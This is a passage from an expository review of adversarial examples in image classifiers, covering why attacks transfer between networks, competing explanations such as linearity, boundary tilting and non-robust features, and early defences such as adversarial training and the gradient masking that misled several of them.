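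| RBF | 16.0% | 54.3% |

The 84.6% excludes every digit that the softmax classifier read correctly. Dividing 54.6 by 84.6 shows that it misread about 65% of the digits that had fooled the maxout network. For every 100 mistakes by the maxout network, the softmax classifier made the same mistake on about 55, chose a different wrong digit on about 10, and read the other 35 correctly. Resemblance to a linear classifier therefore leaves almost half of the maxout network's mistakes unexplained. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* acknowledges that the hypothesis does not explain all of the maxout network's mistakes or all the mistakes that transfer.

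Two networks would sometimes make the same mistake even if they shared only the task. A classifier that picked a wrong digit at random would match the maxout network one time in nine, but some digits look alike, and a damaged 4 usually looks more like a 9 than a 0. These resemblances may explain most of the RBF network's 54.3% agreement with the maxout network. The RBF network also agreed with the softmax classifier 53.6% of the time, which Goodfellow and his co-authors took as a sign that the RBF network itself behaves partly like a linear one. Either way, the linear explanation is specifically supported by the softmax classifier agreeing with the maxout network 30 points more often than the RBF network did.

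The 2013 data contain a better comparison, which the 2014 paper does not use. Szegedy and colleagues also altered training digits to fool a linear softmax classifier with a very heavy weight penalty, and the altered digits fooled two sigmoid networks 48.1% and 47% of the time. Gaussian noise about twice as large fooled them 5% and 4.3% of the time. A linear classifier's errors therefore carry over to deep networks. However, the changes had an average L2 norm of 3.9, more than the distance between the closest 4 and 9 in MNIST, so some of the altered digits may have become hard for a person to read.

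The training method also affects which mistakes networks share. Perturbations made against an ordinary maxout network fooled an adversarially trained one only 19.6% of the time, compared with 89.4% for the ordinary network. Perturbations made against the adversarially trained network fooled the ordinary one 40.9% of the time. Adversarial training changed the rates too much for the data alone to fix the directions in which networks are vulnerable.

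### Networks that tilt the same way

Tanay and Griffin's boundary tilting theory implies another source of shared mistakes, though this is an inference and not one of their results. A small step along a low-variance direction fools every network whose boundary tilts towards the data in that direction. Networks should therefore share errors if training tilts their boundaries along the same low-variance directions.

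Whether adversarial examples transfer between networks depends on what causes the boundary to tilt. The unregularised support vector machine of 2016 tilted its boundary to fit pictures of pure noise. A second machine trained on the same pictures would have the same tilt, but one trained on new noise pictures would fit different chance patterns, so its boundary would tilt in an unrelated direction. If overfitting causes the tilt, adversarial examples should transfer often between networks trained on the same images and rarely between networks trained on different ones.

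The 2013 table partly fits this prediction. Altered digits fooled networks trained on the same half of the data much more often than networks trained on the other half, so some of the tilt may come from the particular images in the training set. But when the alterations were magnified, digits altered for a network trained on one half still fooled a network trained on the other 22% to 50% of the time. Overfitting can't explain those errors, because the networks had no training images in common.

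Shared mistakes would make sense if the tilt of the decision boundary helped to classify new images, because training on either half of the data would then favor it. Tanay and Griffin call this type 1, but they attributed the errors of deep networks to type 2. Shared preprocessing could also explain the mistakes. When Tanay and Griffin rescaled every pixel to the same variance, their classifier put large weights on pixels at the edge of the picture, and other networks trained on rescaled images could easily do the same.

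### Transfer between ImageNet networks

The early tests used digits and small photographs. In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) compared five networks on ImageNet: three ResNets of different depths, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet. They chose 100 photographs that all five classified correctly, altered them to fool one network, and tested the altered photographs on the others.

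Perturbations often transferred when any wrong label counted as a success. Those from a many-step attack fooled each of the other networks on 61% to 95% of the photographs, and those from a single step along the gradient fooled them on 75% to 93%. Gaussian noise transferred far less well. These perturbations were large, at about 23 brightness levels per pixel value on a scale of 0 to 255, roughly 14 times the average distortion that had fooled AlexNet in 2013. Perturbations below 2 levels fooled the network they were designed for but transferred poorly, which matches the effect of stretching perturbations on MNIST.

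When the attacker chose which wrong label to aim for, the attack rarely transferred, and a second network gave the chosen label to only 0% to 4% of the photographs. This weakens but doesn't refute the 2014 claim that networks agree on the wrong class, because that claim was about errors whose label nobody had chosen in advance. In one example from Liu and colleagues, a photograph of an anemone fish was moved along VGG-16's gradient. The three ResNets all switched first to the label "orange", but further from the original image even they disagreed.

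Liu and colleagues also found that the gradients of different networks were close to right angles to each other. They concluded that the 2014 explanation, in which perturbations line up with weights that all the networks share, does not hold on ImageNet.

A rough calculation suggests that this conclusion is too strong. Changing each of a photograph's 150,000 values by 23 steps gives a perturbation with an L2 norm of about 35. The nearest boundary is often far closer. For example, Carlini and Wagner found an average distance of 0.32 for Inception v3. If the boundary were flat and that close, an attacker moving 35 units along another network's gradient would cross it even if the cosine between the two gradients were only 0.01. That cosine (an angle of 89.4 degrees) looks like zero in a table, but it is about four times the typical cosine between random directions in so many dimensions. Nearly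 perpendicular gradients therefore rule out the explanation that the networks have nearly the same weights, but not the weaker claim that an adversarial example will transfer if the gradients have a positive dot product and the perturbation is long enough.

However, the gradient does not stay constant over such distances. Liu and colleagues found that moving the photograph against VGG-16's gradient at first made the correct label more probable, but led to a misclassification after a much shorter distance than moving it in a random direction. They attributed this to the nonlinearity of the loss.

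Their maps of the decision boundaries explain transfer more directly. In a plane through the fish photograph, the boundaries of the regions that the five networks labelled correctly were closely aligned. VGG-16 also had a small hole of wrong answers inside its correct region, which the other networks lacked. An attack that stops in this hole fools only VGG-16. This is the sort of error that the pocket explanation describes, but it does not transfer. The map covers only one photograph and two directions, so the hole may connect to a larger region of errors elsewhere.

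Because the outer boundaries align, an attacker can look for a perturbation that crosses all of them. Liu and colleagues optimised each perturbation against four networks at once and tested it on the fifth. The fifth network gave the attacker's chosen label 11% to 46% of the time, although these perturbations were also somewhat larger, at about 30 steps per value. When any wrong label counted as a success, perturbations of only 17 steps left the fifth network classifying at most 6% of the photographs correctly. The perturbations also worked on Clarifai.com, a commercial image classifier with its own labels, whose training data and architecture the attackers did not know. It gave irrelevant labels for 76% of the images altered to get a chosen label from four networks, and for 57% of those altered for VGG-16 alone.

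These results support the linearity hypothesis and boundary tilting more than the pocket explanation, because they show broad regions of error beyond similar decision boundaries. They do not explain why five different networks have similar boundaries.

### Fragile patterns that predict the class

One explanation is that the images themselves contain faint patterns that any good classifier will learn. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, made this idea precise for two classes, labelled +1 and −1. A feature is any function *f* that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. It is useful if it agrees with the label *y* on average:

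E[ *y* *f*(*x*) ] > 0

It is robustly useful if it still agrees with the label after an attacker has made the worst allowed change *δ* to every image:

E[ min over *δ* of *y* *f*(*x* + *δ*) ] > 0

A non-robust feature passes the first test but not the second. The brightness clue in the line pictures of Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard is an example. Its scaled value is +1 for every vertical picture and −1 for every horizontal one, so it predicts the label perfectly. But an attacker who can change each pixel by 2*a* can reverse it on every picture. The direction of the line is a robust feature, because reversing it takes a change a person would see.

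Ordinary training rewards any feature that predicts the label, robust or not. Two networks trained on the same task are therefore likely to learn some of the same non-robust features, and a perturbation that reverses one of these shared features can fool both networks.

Ilyas and colleagues looked for such features in real images by training a network only on adversarial examples labelled with the attacker's target class. The network still classified ordinary images well, so the perturbations must have contained patterns that also distinguish, say, real cats from real dogs.

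One version of the experiment chose the target class at random, so an image's visible content did not predict its label. Another version gave all images of a class the same wrong label, for example labeling every dog a cat. A network could then have learned that dog shapes mean "cat", and it would have misclassified every ordinary dog. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) points out that networks learned the non-robust features even in this version.

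Ilyas and colleagues also tried to remove non-robust features. For each training image, they took an unrelated image and adjusted its pixels until the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained network responded to both in the same way. The new image contained mainly the features that the robust network used. Ordinary training on these images produced a network that was accurate and also fairly robust. When they repeated the procedure with an ordinary network, the new classifier was accurate but had almost no robustness. Both results held when the new classifier had a different architecture, so a different kind of network could learn the same features.

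The theory does not cover every adversarial example. The critic Nakkiran constructed some that teach a network nothing that works on ordinary images. Another critic, Goh, objected to the definition of a useful non-robust feature. Suppose a robust feature, such as the presence of ears, is added to a meaningless pattern that an attacker can easily change. The sum predicts the label because of the ears, but the attacker can reverse it by changing the pattern. It therefore counts as a useful non-robust feature, even though the pattern contains no information about the label.

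Goh's construction has the same form as a tilted boundary, whose score combines a useful direction with one in which the data hardly vary. Ilyas and colleagues granted that their definition allows such cases but argued that their experiment excludes them. If the perturbations had changed only meaningless patterns, the new network would have learned to associate those patterns with the labels, which would not have helped it classify ordinary images. The argument shows that at least some of the perturbations contain useful patterns, but not that all do.

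The non-robust features account is closest to the 2015 analysis by Fawzi and colleagues, in which a classifier is fragile because it relies on a faint clue that happens to separate the classes. It is also compatible with the linearity hypothesis, since many faint clues can add up in a weighted sum. It fits the pockets explanation less well, because pockets don't explain why training on perturbations made for one network should help another classify ordinary images. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* allows for both kinds of error and uses the term "adversarial bugs" for blind spots specific to one set of weights. These bugs should transfer poorly, like the hole that Liu and colleagues found in the region where VGG-16 classifies correctly.

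### Features that share directions

More recent work traces shared errors to the way networks store features. Here a feature is a direction in the activations of a layer, such as a direction that stands for "has wheels". A layer with *d* units has room for only *d* perpendicular directions, but it can store more features than that if the directions overlap slightly and few features are active at once. This is called superposition. The cost is interference. If feature *i* has strength *aᵢ* and direction *vᵢ* of length 1, the network reads feature *j* as

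*aⱼ* + Σ *aᵢ* (*vⱼ*·*vᵢ*), summed over all other features *i*

On ordinary images, most of the *aᵢ* are zero and the sum stays small, but an attacker can raise many features slightly at once. If 50 features each overlap with feature *j* by 0.1, raising each of them by 0.1 raises the reading of *j* by 0.5. This is the same arithmetic as in the 2014 dot-product argument, applied to features instead of pixels.

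Elhage and colleagues suggested in 2022 that superposition contributes to adversarial vulnerability. Gorton and Lewis tested this idea on small networks that compress 100 features into 20 units and then reconstruct them. Networks with more superposition were generally easier to attack, and adversarial training reduced superposition. In the last stage of ResNet18, a many-step attack activated 2.8 times as many features as clean images did. Gorton and Lewis could not vary superposition directly in a real network, so they could not measure how much of the vulnerability it causes. They also did not test whether adversarial examples transfer between networks.

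Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) tested this on an artificial task in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*. Each input contains several numbers that count as evidence for each class, and the correct class is the one with the largest total. The network is entirely linear, but it must pass the evidence through a layer with fewer units than there are classes. Because the rule is known, the researchers could check whether a perturbation had changed the correct class or only the network's prediction.

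They proved that the most effective attack on class *j* in favour of class *k* changes the evidence for every class *i* in proportion to

*wᵢ* · (*wₖ* − *wⱼ*)

where the *w* are the directions that the network uses for the classes. If these directions are perpendicular, the expression is zero for every class other than *j* and *k*, so the attacker has to change the evidence that really decides the answer. With as many units as classes, the team found no adversarial examples in 1,000 attempts. With fewer units, a standard many-step attack found perturbations that closely matched the formula, with cosines of 0.92 to 0.97.

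The formula depends only on the angles between the class directions, so two networks with the same angles have the same best attacks, even if one arrangement is a rotated copy of the other. A network benefits from keeping features apart if they often occur together, so Stevinson and colleagues controlled the angles by changing the correlations in the data. When the inputs were independent, networks with different random starting weights arranged the classes differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When inputs occurred in pairs, 33% transferred. When a single pattern of correlation linked all the classes, the networks arranged them almost identically, and 98% transferred.

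This modifies the 2014 answer, because the networks were all linear and learned the same task, yet they shared few errors unless the data also fixed how they stored the classes. Linearity made the attacks easy to find but did not cause the vulnerability, since linear networks with enough units were not vulnerable. The result gives more support to the idea that inflexible classifiers are fragile, because robustness fell as the team packed more classes into the same number of units.

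Stevinson and colleagues then examined vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of small patches, after inserting a narrow layer before the final scores. On CIFAR-10, with two units for ten classes, the overlaps between class directions predicted how an attack would affect the scores of classes other than the original and the target, with a correlation of 0.89. But this network classified only 58.7% of ordinary images correctly. With ten units, accuracy rose to 89.3% and the correlation fell to 0.16. Networks trained from different random starts still had similar overlaps at that width, with a correlation of 0.80 between them. This shared pattern of interference had little influence on the attacks, so it can explain little of whatever transfer occurs between the networks.

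## How the explanations shaped the first defences

Because adversarial examples often transfer between networks, keeping a network's weights secret does not protect it. Researchers therefore tried to make networks harder to fool, and most early attempts were based on one of the competing explanations. Several of these defences seemed very effective until researchers tested them with stronger attacks.

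### Training on harvested errors

If errors lie in pockets that random sampling almost never hits, a defender has to search for them. Szegedy and colleagues pointed out that engineers already trained vision networks on randomly distorted copies of each image, but that these copies are highly correlated and use the data inefficiently. They proposed searching for the errors and training on them instead, and compared this to hard-negative mining, an older computer vision practice of collecting the examples a model gets most wrong and giving them extra weight.

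"Intriguing properties of neural networks" (2013) reports a preliminary MNIST experiment that mixed a pool of adversarial examples into the training set and kept replacing a random part of the pool with new ones. A network with two hidden layers of 100 units reached a test error below 1.2% on unaltered digits. The test error for a network of that size was about 1.6% with a weight penalty alone, and about 1.3% with carefully applied dropout, which switches off random units during training. The paper gives no figure for how well the retrained network resisted a new attack, so it doesn't show whether the errors near each digit had gone.

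The method helped only when they also perturbed the outputs of each hidden layer and trained the layers above on the results. A year later, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy found a weakness in that approach. When a network's units have no upper limit on their output, training on perturbed hidden layers makes the hidden outputs very large. For example, doubling every output of a layer and halving the weights applied to those outputs leaves the predictions unchanged. This halves the effect of a fixed-size perturbation to that layer, but the network is no harder to fool through its pixels.

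### Cleaning the input, then flattening the network

Another way to deal with pockets is to move the image out of them before classifying it. The autoencoders of Gu and Rigazio did this well, but an autoencoder and a classifier together form a longer network, whose gradient an attacker can compute. This combined network was easier to fool than the classifier alone. Gu and Rigazio suggested that this was because the autoencoder had learned without knowledge of the classification task, and so had blind spots of its own. They wrote that denoising autoencoders, which learn only to remove random noise, had the same weakness.

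They concluded that the protection had to be part of the classifier's own training, and built what they called a deep contractive network. It resembles the proposal by Szegedy and colleagues, untested in 2013, to penalise each layer's limit on how far it can stretch a change. The contractive network adds this penalty to the loss at every training image:

Σⱼ *λⱼ* ‖∂*hⱼ*/∂*hⱼ*₋₁‖

Here *hⱼ* is the output of layer *j*, the fraction is the table of slopes that relates each output of the layer to each of its inputs, and the norm is the square root of the sum of the squared slopes. The constants *λⱼ* set the strength of the penalty. The penalty depends on the slopes only at the training images, whereas the 2013 limits hold for every possible input. Gu and Rigazio would have preferred to penalise the slopes of the whole network, but that took too much computation. They conceded that penalising each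 layer separately reduces what the network can learn.

The table gives the average distortion that the 2013 search needed, so higher is better.

| Network | Distortion, classifier alone | Distortion, autoencoder in front | Distortion, contractive network | Test error, alone | Test error, contractive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two layers of 100 units | 0.084 | 0.049 | 0.107 | 1.8% | 2.3% |
| Two layers of 200 units | 0.087 | 0.051 | 0.102 | 1.6% | 2.0% |
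| Autoencoder-based | 0.098 | 0.043 | 0.106 | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Convolutional | 0.095 | 0.038 | 0.106 | 0.9% | 1.2% |

The penalty raised the distortion the attack needed by 8% to 27%, but the attack still fooled the contractive networks on every digit. Adding Gaussian noise to the input and all hidden layers during training achieved much of the same gain with less computation. For the network with 200 units per layer, this noise raised the distortion from 0.087 to 0.099, compared with 0.102 for the contractive penalty and 0.108 for the penalty combined with input noise.

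### Cheap adversarial training

The linearity hypothesis had a more practical consequence. Because the fast gradient sign method is so cheap, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy could make new adversarial examples at every training step, against the network as it stood, and minimise the average of two losses:

½ *J*(*x*, *y*) + ½ *J*(*x* + *ε* sign(*g*), *y*)

The first term is the ordinary loss on the image and the second is the loss on its attacked copy.

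On MNIST, with an *ε* of 0.25, adversarial training cut a maxout network's error under the one-step attack from 89.4% to 17.9%, though the network still made its remaining mistakes with an average confidence of 81.4%. It also improved accuracy on unaltered digits, the result the paper stressed. A network with 1,600 units per layer overfitted slightly in ordinary training and misread 1.14% of the test digits. With adversarial training, its error averaged 0.782% over five runs, about as good as the best earlier result of 0.79% for methods that ignore the layout of the pixels.

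Goodfellow and his co-authors ran control experiments to check that the direction of the perturbation mattered. They trained similar networks on digits with random noise, either moving every pixel up or down by 0.25 or changing each pixel by a random amount of up to 0.25. The one-step attack still fooled these networks on 86.2% and 90.4% of the digits, respectively. This result is expected from the dot-product argument, because random noise has an average dot product of zero with any fixed direction and often makes an image easier to classify.

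Gu and Rigazio got only a small benefit from noise, so their result conflicts with this less than it seems to. A distortion of 0.099 corresponds to an L2 norm of about 2.8, while moving every pixel by 0.25 gives a norm of 7. A defence that increases the distance to the nearest error from 2.4 to 2.8 would have little visible effect against a perturbation that large.

### Units that saturate

A more direct response to the linearity hypothesis is to build networks that are less linear. Goodfellow and his co-authors had tried quadratic units and deep RBF networks, but could not train any that both resisted the attack and fitted the data. Nayebi and Ganguli (2017), in *Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks*, kept ordinary units but changed how they were used. They took the idea from the branches of nerve cells, where switch-like responses limit a cell to simply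 adding up roughly ten to a hundred inputs.

Nayebi and Ganguli added a penalty that pushes every unit towards the flat parts of its activation curve, where a small change in the input barely changes the output. They increased the penalty gradually during training. The table gives accuracy on MNIST under the one-step attack with an *ε* of 0.25.

| Training | Sigmoid network | ReLU network | Convolutional network |
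|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0% | 0.4% | 5.6% |
| Adversarial | 81.7% | 91.0% | 83.8% |
| Saturating | 94.4% | 94.6% | 98.5% |

The saturating networks did best, although they were not trained on adversarial examples. They lost almost no accuracy on unaltered digits, except for the ReLU network, whose accuracy fell from 98.1% to 95.2%. Nayebi and Ganguli also reported that the saturating networks resisted attacks with many steps.

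Within weeks, Brendel and Bethge (2017) offered a less flattering explanation in *Comment on "Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks"*. They trained their own saturated networks and examined the gradients the attack used. More than 98% of the entries were exactly zero, and the rest were sixteen orders of magnitude smaller than in an ordinary network. For 97.9% of the images the whole gradient was zero, so the attack left those images unchanged.

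The cause is rounding. The slope of a sigmoid is its output times one minus its output. In 32-bit arithmetic, an input above about 17 produces an output that rounds to exactly 1, so the computed slope is 0. The true slope is tiny but not zero, and the attack needs only its sign.

Brendel and Bethge recovered the gradient by making the sigmoids less steep when computing it. This hardly changes the outputs of saturated units, but it brings the slopes back into a range that a computer can represent. They then fed the adversarial examples to the original, saturated network. Its accuracy was 97.2% on unaltered digits and 96.6% under the plain one-step attack, but 1.7% under the corrected one. The accuracy of a saturated ReLU network fell from 98.0% to 8.4% after a similar correction to its final layer. Brendel and Bethge did not have Nayebi and Ganguli's code, so they could not rule out differences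 between the networks, and they did not test a convolutional one. Taking more steps would not have exposed the problem, since an attack that starts from a gradient of zero never moves.

### Cropping the picture

In *Foveation-based Mechanisms Alleviate Adversarial Examples* (2015), Luo, Boix and colleagues based a defence on a narrower version of the linearity hypothesis. Objects appear at many positions and sizes in ImageNet photographs, but not in MNIST or CIFAR-10. When Luo and colleagues confined a perturbation to the object, it did nearly as much damage as the whole perturbation. When they confined it to the background, accuracy was about 40 points higher. They also found that the score changed almost linearly as they added more of the perturbation to a photograph, but that the network's response to the perturbation alone was unrelated to its effect on the photograph. They concluded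 that networks are locally linear in the parts of an image where they recognise an object, but may not be linear elsewhere.

If that is right, the score of an attacked image after cropping is the sum of a part from the cropped object and a part from the cropped perturbation. The first part should survive because the network has learned to recognise objects at different positions and sizes, but the second should shrink because the network has never learned to respond to shifted and rescaled perturbations.

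The attack used the 2013 search to find the smallest change that pushed the right label out of the network's top five guesses. It reduced the top-five accuracy of AlexNet, GoogLeNet and VGG from 78–87% to 1% or less. Cropping to the object with a hand-drawn box restored accuracy to 78–83%, and cropping to regions that a program picked out as eye-catching restored it to 71–82%. When Luo and colleagues computed the attack on the cropped object, accuracy fell again, to 2–3%, but moving the crop slightly brought it back to 77–83%. They argued that a defender can always choose a different crop from the one the attacker expected.

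The test favours the defence, because minimal perturbations are the easiest to undo. An attacker who expects random crops can optimise against many of them at once, much as Warren He and colleagues did with shifted copies of an image. Luo and colleagues' own gain was smaller, 30 to 40 points, when the perturbations had a fixed, barely visible size.

### Richer models and stronger penalties

The 2015 analysis suggested using a more flexible classifier, which Mądry and colleagues later found useful mainly in combination with adversarial training. Boundary tilting suggested stronger regularisation, but Tanay and Griffin found that this straightened the boundary of a linear classifier only when the penalty acted on weights attached directly to the pixels.

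A heavy weight penalty can reduce accuracy. Among the softmax classifiers that Szegedy and colleagues trained directly on pixels, the one with the heaviest penalty was the hardest to fool, but it misread 20% of the test digits, compared with 7.4% for the one with the lightest.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy showed how such penalties are related to adversarial training. With ‖*w*‖₁ for the sum of the absolute weights, adversarial training of a two-class linear classifier minimises

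log( 1 + exp( *ε*‖*w*‖₁ − *y*(*w*·*x* + *b*) ) )

while an L1 weight penalty adds a multiple of ‖*w*‖₁ to the ordinary loss. Suppose *ε*‖*w*‖₁ is 2 and the classifier gets an image right with a score of 10. The adversarial loss is then only about 0.0003, because the image is safe even after the worst perturbation. An L1 penalty with a coefficient of *ε* would still add 2 to the loss. It keeps shrinking the weights long after the classifier has become robust.

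An L1 weight penalty is even harsher in deep networks, because it assumes that an attacker can do the worst possible damage to every unit at once. When Goodfellow et al. applied one to the first layer of a maxout network, a coefficient of 0.0025 left the network stuck at more than 5% error on its training digits. That coefficient was a hundredth of the *ε* that worked for adversarial training. Smaller coefficients let the network train but did not improve its test error.

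Regularisation was no more decisive on photographs. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, trained Inception v3 on ImageNet with adversarial examples and varied the other regularisers. Reducing the weight penalty lowered accuracy on both unaltered and attacked images. Removing dropout, or a technique that softens the training labels, raised accuracy on attacked images by 1 to 1.5 points and lowered it slightly on unaltered ones. They also noted that the best ImageNet networks of the time typically had high error on their own training images. Such networks are not overfitting much in the usual sense, which is some evidence against the view that overfitting tilts their boundaries.

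### Why one-step training misled

Kurakin and colleagues were the first to apply adversarial training to a dataset as large as ImageNet. They replaced half of the photographs in every batch of 32 with adversarial versions. Their one-step attack moved each image towards the class that the network considered least likely, with a randomly chosen perturbation size of up to 16 on the 0 to 255 pixel scale. The table shows the share of photographs that the network classified correctly when each pixel value could change by up to 8.

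| Attack | Ordinary training | One-step adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.4% | 77.6% |
| One step towards the least likely class | 27.2% | 74.5% |
| Ten steps towards the least likely class | 1.8% | 3.0% |
| Ten steps away from the correct class | 26.4% | 23.5% |

The network was almost as accurate against the one-step attack as on unaltered photographs. The training barely improved accuracy against the ten-step attack, and in one case slightly reduced it. Kurakin and colleagues also tried training on many-step examples, without success, and suspected that much larger networks might be necessary.

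Kurakin and colleagues also found that a network trained on the ordinary fast gradient sign method became more accurate on attacked photographs than on unaltered ones, an effect they called label leaking. The attack uses the correct label to compute the perturbation, and a single step is so simple that the network can learn to infer the label from the perturbation. The 3s and 7s of the 2014 experiment are an extreme case, since a network that learned to detect the attack's fixed pattern could use it to identify the digit. Kurakin and colleagues advised computing attacks without the true label. *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) observed the effect even in attacks computed this way, and argued that it is a natural result of one-step adversarial training.

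*Ensemble Adversarial Training* traced the problem to the training objective. One-step training teaches a network to have a low loss on the image that the one-step attack produces. The loss there can be low because no harmful perturbation is within reach, or because the gradient misdirects the attack. Suppose that, very close to the image, the loss rises as a certain pixel gets darker. The attack darkens the pixel and ends up where the loss is still low. Brightening the pixel would have lowered the loss over a short distance and then raised it steeply, but the attack misses this because it uses only the gradient at the original image. This is gradient masking, and saturated networks produce another form of it.

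The paper examined the adversarially trained Inception v3 of Kurakin and colleagues. On this network, the one-step attack reached only 7% of the loss that a many-step attack reached, compared with 19% on an ordinary Inception v3. The average length of the gradient at the image had grown from 0.10 to 0.17, but the gradient pointed in a direction less useful to the attack. The next table gives error rates when each pixel value can change by up to 16.

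| Attack | Ordinary Inception v3 | After one-step adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0% | 22.0% |
| One step | 69.6% | 26.6% |
| Two steps | 86.3% | 58.3% |
| Small random step, then one step | 80.0% | 64.8% |
| Strongest attack transferred from other networks | 51.2% | 40.8% |

A random move of half the permitted size, followed by one gradient step, more than doubled the error of the defended network. It did better than two gradient steps, so for the first step the gradient at the image was a worse guide than a random direction. Attacks made without any knowledge of the defended network also beat the one-step attack that used its weights. This is a warning sign, because an attacker who knows the weights should do at least as well as one who doesn't.

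In hindsight, the 2014 results showed a hint of the same thing. The adversarially trained maxout network misread 17.9% of adversarial digits made with its own gradient, but 19.6% of those made against an ordinary network. Kurakin and colleagues checked that network for label leaking and found only 79 cases among 10,000 test digits, too few to notice at the time.

*Ensemble Adversarial Training* proposed making some of the training examples with other networks whose weights stay fixed, because training a network can't weaken an attack that doesn't depend on it. With this method, the strongest transferred attack fooled Inception v3 on 34.0% of photographs instead of 40.8%. But the new networks were about as weak as the old ones against an attacker who knows the weights and takes many steps.

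One of them won the first round of a 2017 competition in which competitors attacked one another's defences without seeing the weights. The winner of the final round used a method for removing adversarial noise. Its accuracy averaged 95.3% over all the attacks but was only 11.8% against some of them. The best worst-case score was 53.6%, from a team that randomly perturbed each image before classifying it.

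### Training against many steps

Mądry and colleagues began with the goal and worked back to the method. They wanted the weights *θ* that minimise the loss under the worst allowed perturbation:

minimise over *θ* the average of [ max over allowed *δ* of loss(*θ*, *x* + *δ*, *y*) ]

If the inner maximum is small, no allowed attack can succeed. The one-step attack estimates this maximum crudely. The many-step attack estimates it better but could still miss a few rare, high peaks in the loss.

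To find out, they restarted the attack from 100,000 random points within the allowed range around each of several test images. The attacks ended at widely separated points, but their final losses were close together, with no outliers. They concluded that a network that resists this attack should resist any attack that relies on gradients. Some of the perturbations had a negative dot product with the gradient at the original image, so the 2014 account, in which the perturbation points roughly along the gradient, does not cover them.

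Their MNIST network kept more than 89% accuracy against the strongest attacks they tried, and their CIFAR-10 network kept 46%. Against attacks transferred from other networks, the MNIST network kept over 95% and the CIFAR-10 network over 64%.

The MNIST result is less impressive than it looks. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* points out that rounding every pixel to black or white gives similar robustness without adversarial training. A black pixel that an attacker brightens by 0.3 is still closer to black than to white, so rounding erases the perturbation. This shortcut does not work for photographs.

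Many-step training takes a lot of computation, since a ten-step attack needs ten extra gradients for every image in every pass through the data. One-step methods have therefore stayed in use, with safeguards against masking. *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training* (2020) describes how this failure develops. Early in training, the one-step attack raises the loss about as much as the many-step attack does, but later the two increases differ widely.

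The collapse still occurs. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) starts from a fast method that collapses in half of its runs. With an added check for trouble during training, none of four runs collapsed, and a small residual network reached 50.45% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack. Only a many-step method did better in the comparison, and it took several times as much computation. The gap between fast and many-step training widens for larger perturbations. In *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), one fast method came within about a point of ten-step training on CIFAR-100 when pixel values could change by up to 8. When they could change by up to 32, it fell to 0%, against 4.1% for ten-step training.

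### Robust accuracy in 2025 and 2026

The usual CIFAR-10 test uses AutoAttack and allows every pixel value to change by up to 8 on the 0 to 255 scale. *Auto-ART* (2026) describes one model's accuracy of 70.69% as state of the art among ten models from a public leaderboard, but that model dates from 2023, and the 2024 scaling study reports a higher figure of 73.71%. *VanillaBench* (2026), which covers a different selection, reports 27% to 64%. The best networks still misclassify more than a quarter of the images under attack, nine years after Mądry and colleagues reported 46% accuracy.

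The usual limit for ImageNet is 4, which is half as large. *VanillaBench* reports 26% to 64% for robust models. A large transformer called MeanSparse Swin-L gets 62.12% and classifies 78.80% of unaltered photographs correctly. The best ordinary model in the comparison gets 93.58%. On CIFAR-10, every robust model was less accurate on unaltered images than an ordinary network of the same design, by 4.8 to 7.8 points for the closest matches.

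These percentages hold only for the stated size and type of perturbation. In the 2025 study of fast training, a small network trained with ten steps kept 47.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against perturbations of up to 8, 22.3% against perturbations of up to 16, and 11.5% against perturbations of up to 32.

Cleaning the input has also returned in a stronger form. A diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step, can remove a perturbation before the image reaches the classifier. *NADD* (2026) reports that its version of this method beats adversarial training on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, but does worse under a many-step attack that averages its gradients over the random noise in the cleaning process. The second result matters more because a defence should be judged against the strongest attack.

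### Evidence about the causes

Adversarial training has lasted longest of the first defences, but it assumes very little about what causes adversarial examples. It finds an image close to each training image that raises the loss, then trains the model to lower the loss there. This should help whether the cause is a steep score, a tilted boundary or a boundary that is too simple, so its success is not evidence for one of these explanations over the others.

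The 46% result on CIFAR-10 counts against the 2013 explanation based on low-probability pockets, because it was measured on test images, which were not used in training. If the errors sat in unrelated pockets around each image, removing those near the training images would not have helped with the test images.

The failure of one-step training is more informative about linearity. As in the networks that Qin and colleagues trained on weak attacks, one-step training curved the loss around each image until the linear prediction failed, but stronger attacks still succeeded. Near-linearity therefore results from ordinary training, and a different training method can remove it without making the network any safer.

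Saturating networks were the most direct test of the idea that nonlinearity protects against adversarial examples. In the version Brendel and Bethge rebuilt, most units had become switches, which are about as far from linear as a unit can get, but a corrected one-step attack still fooled the network on more than 98% of the digits. This result covers only small MNIST networks and leaves open whether another nonlinear design would do better. Goodfellow and his co-authors hoped for this from RBF units that nobody could yet train.

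Gu and Rigazio concluded from their own failures that the weakness has more to do with the training procedure and its objective than with the network's architecture. This conclusion bears on the 2015 analysis, and the later CIFAR-10 results support it, since adversarial training made the same architecture far more robust. The boundary tilting explanation also attributes the weakness to training, but it never had a comparable test, because none of these defences was designed to straighten a deep network's boundary without changing anything else.
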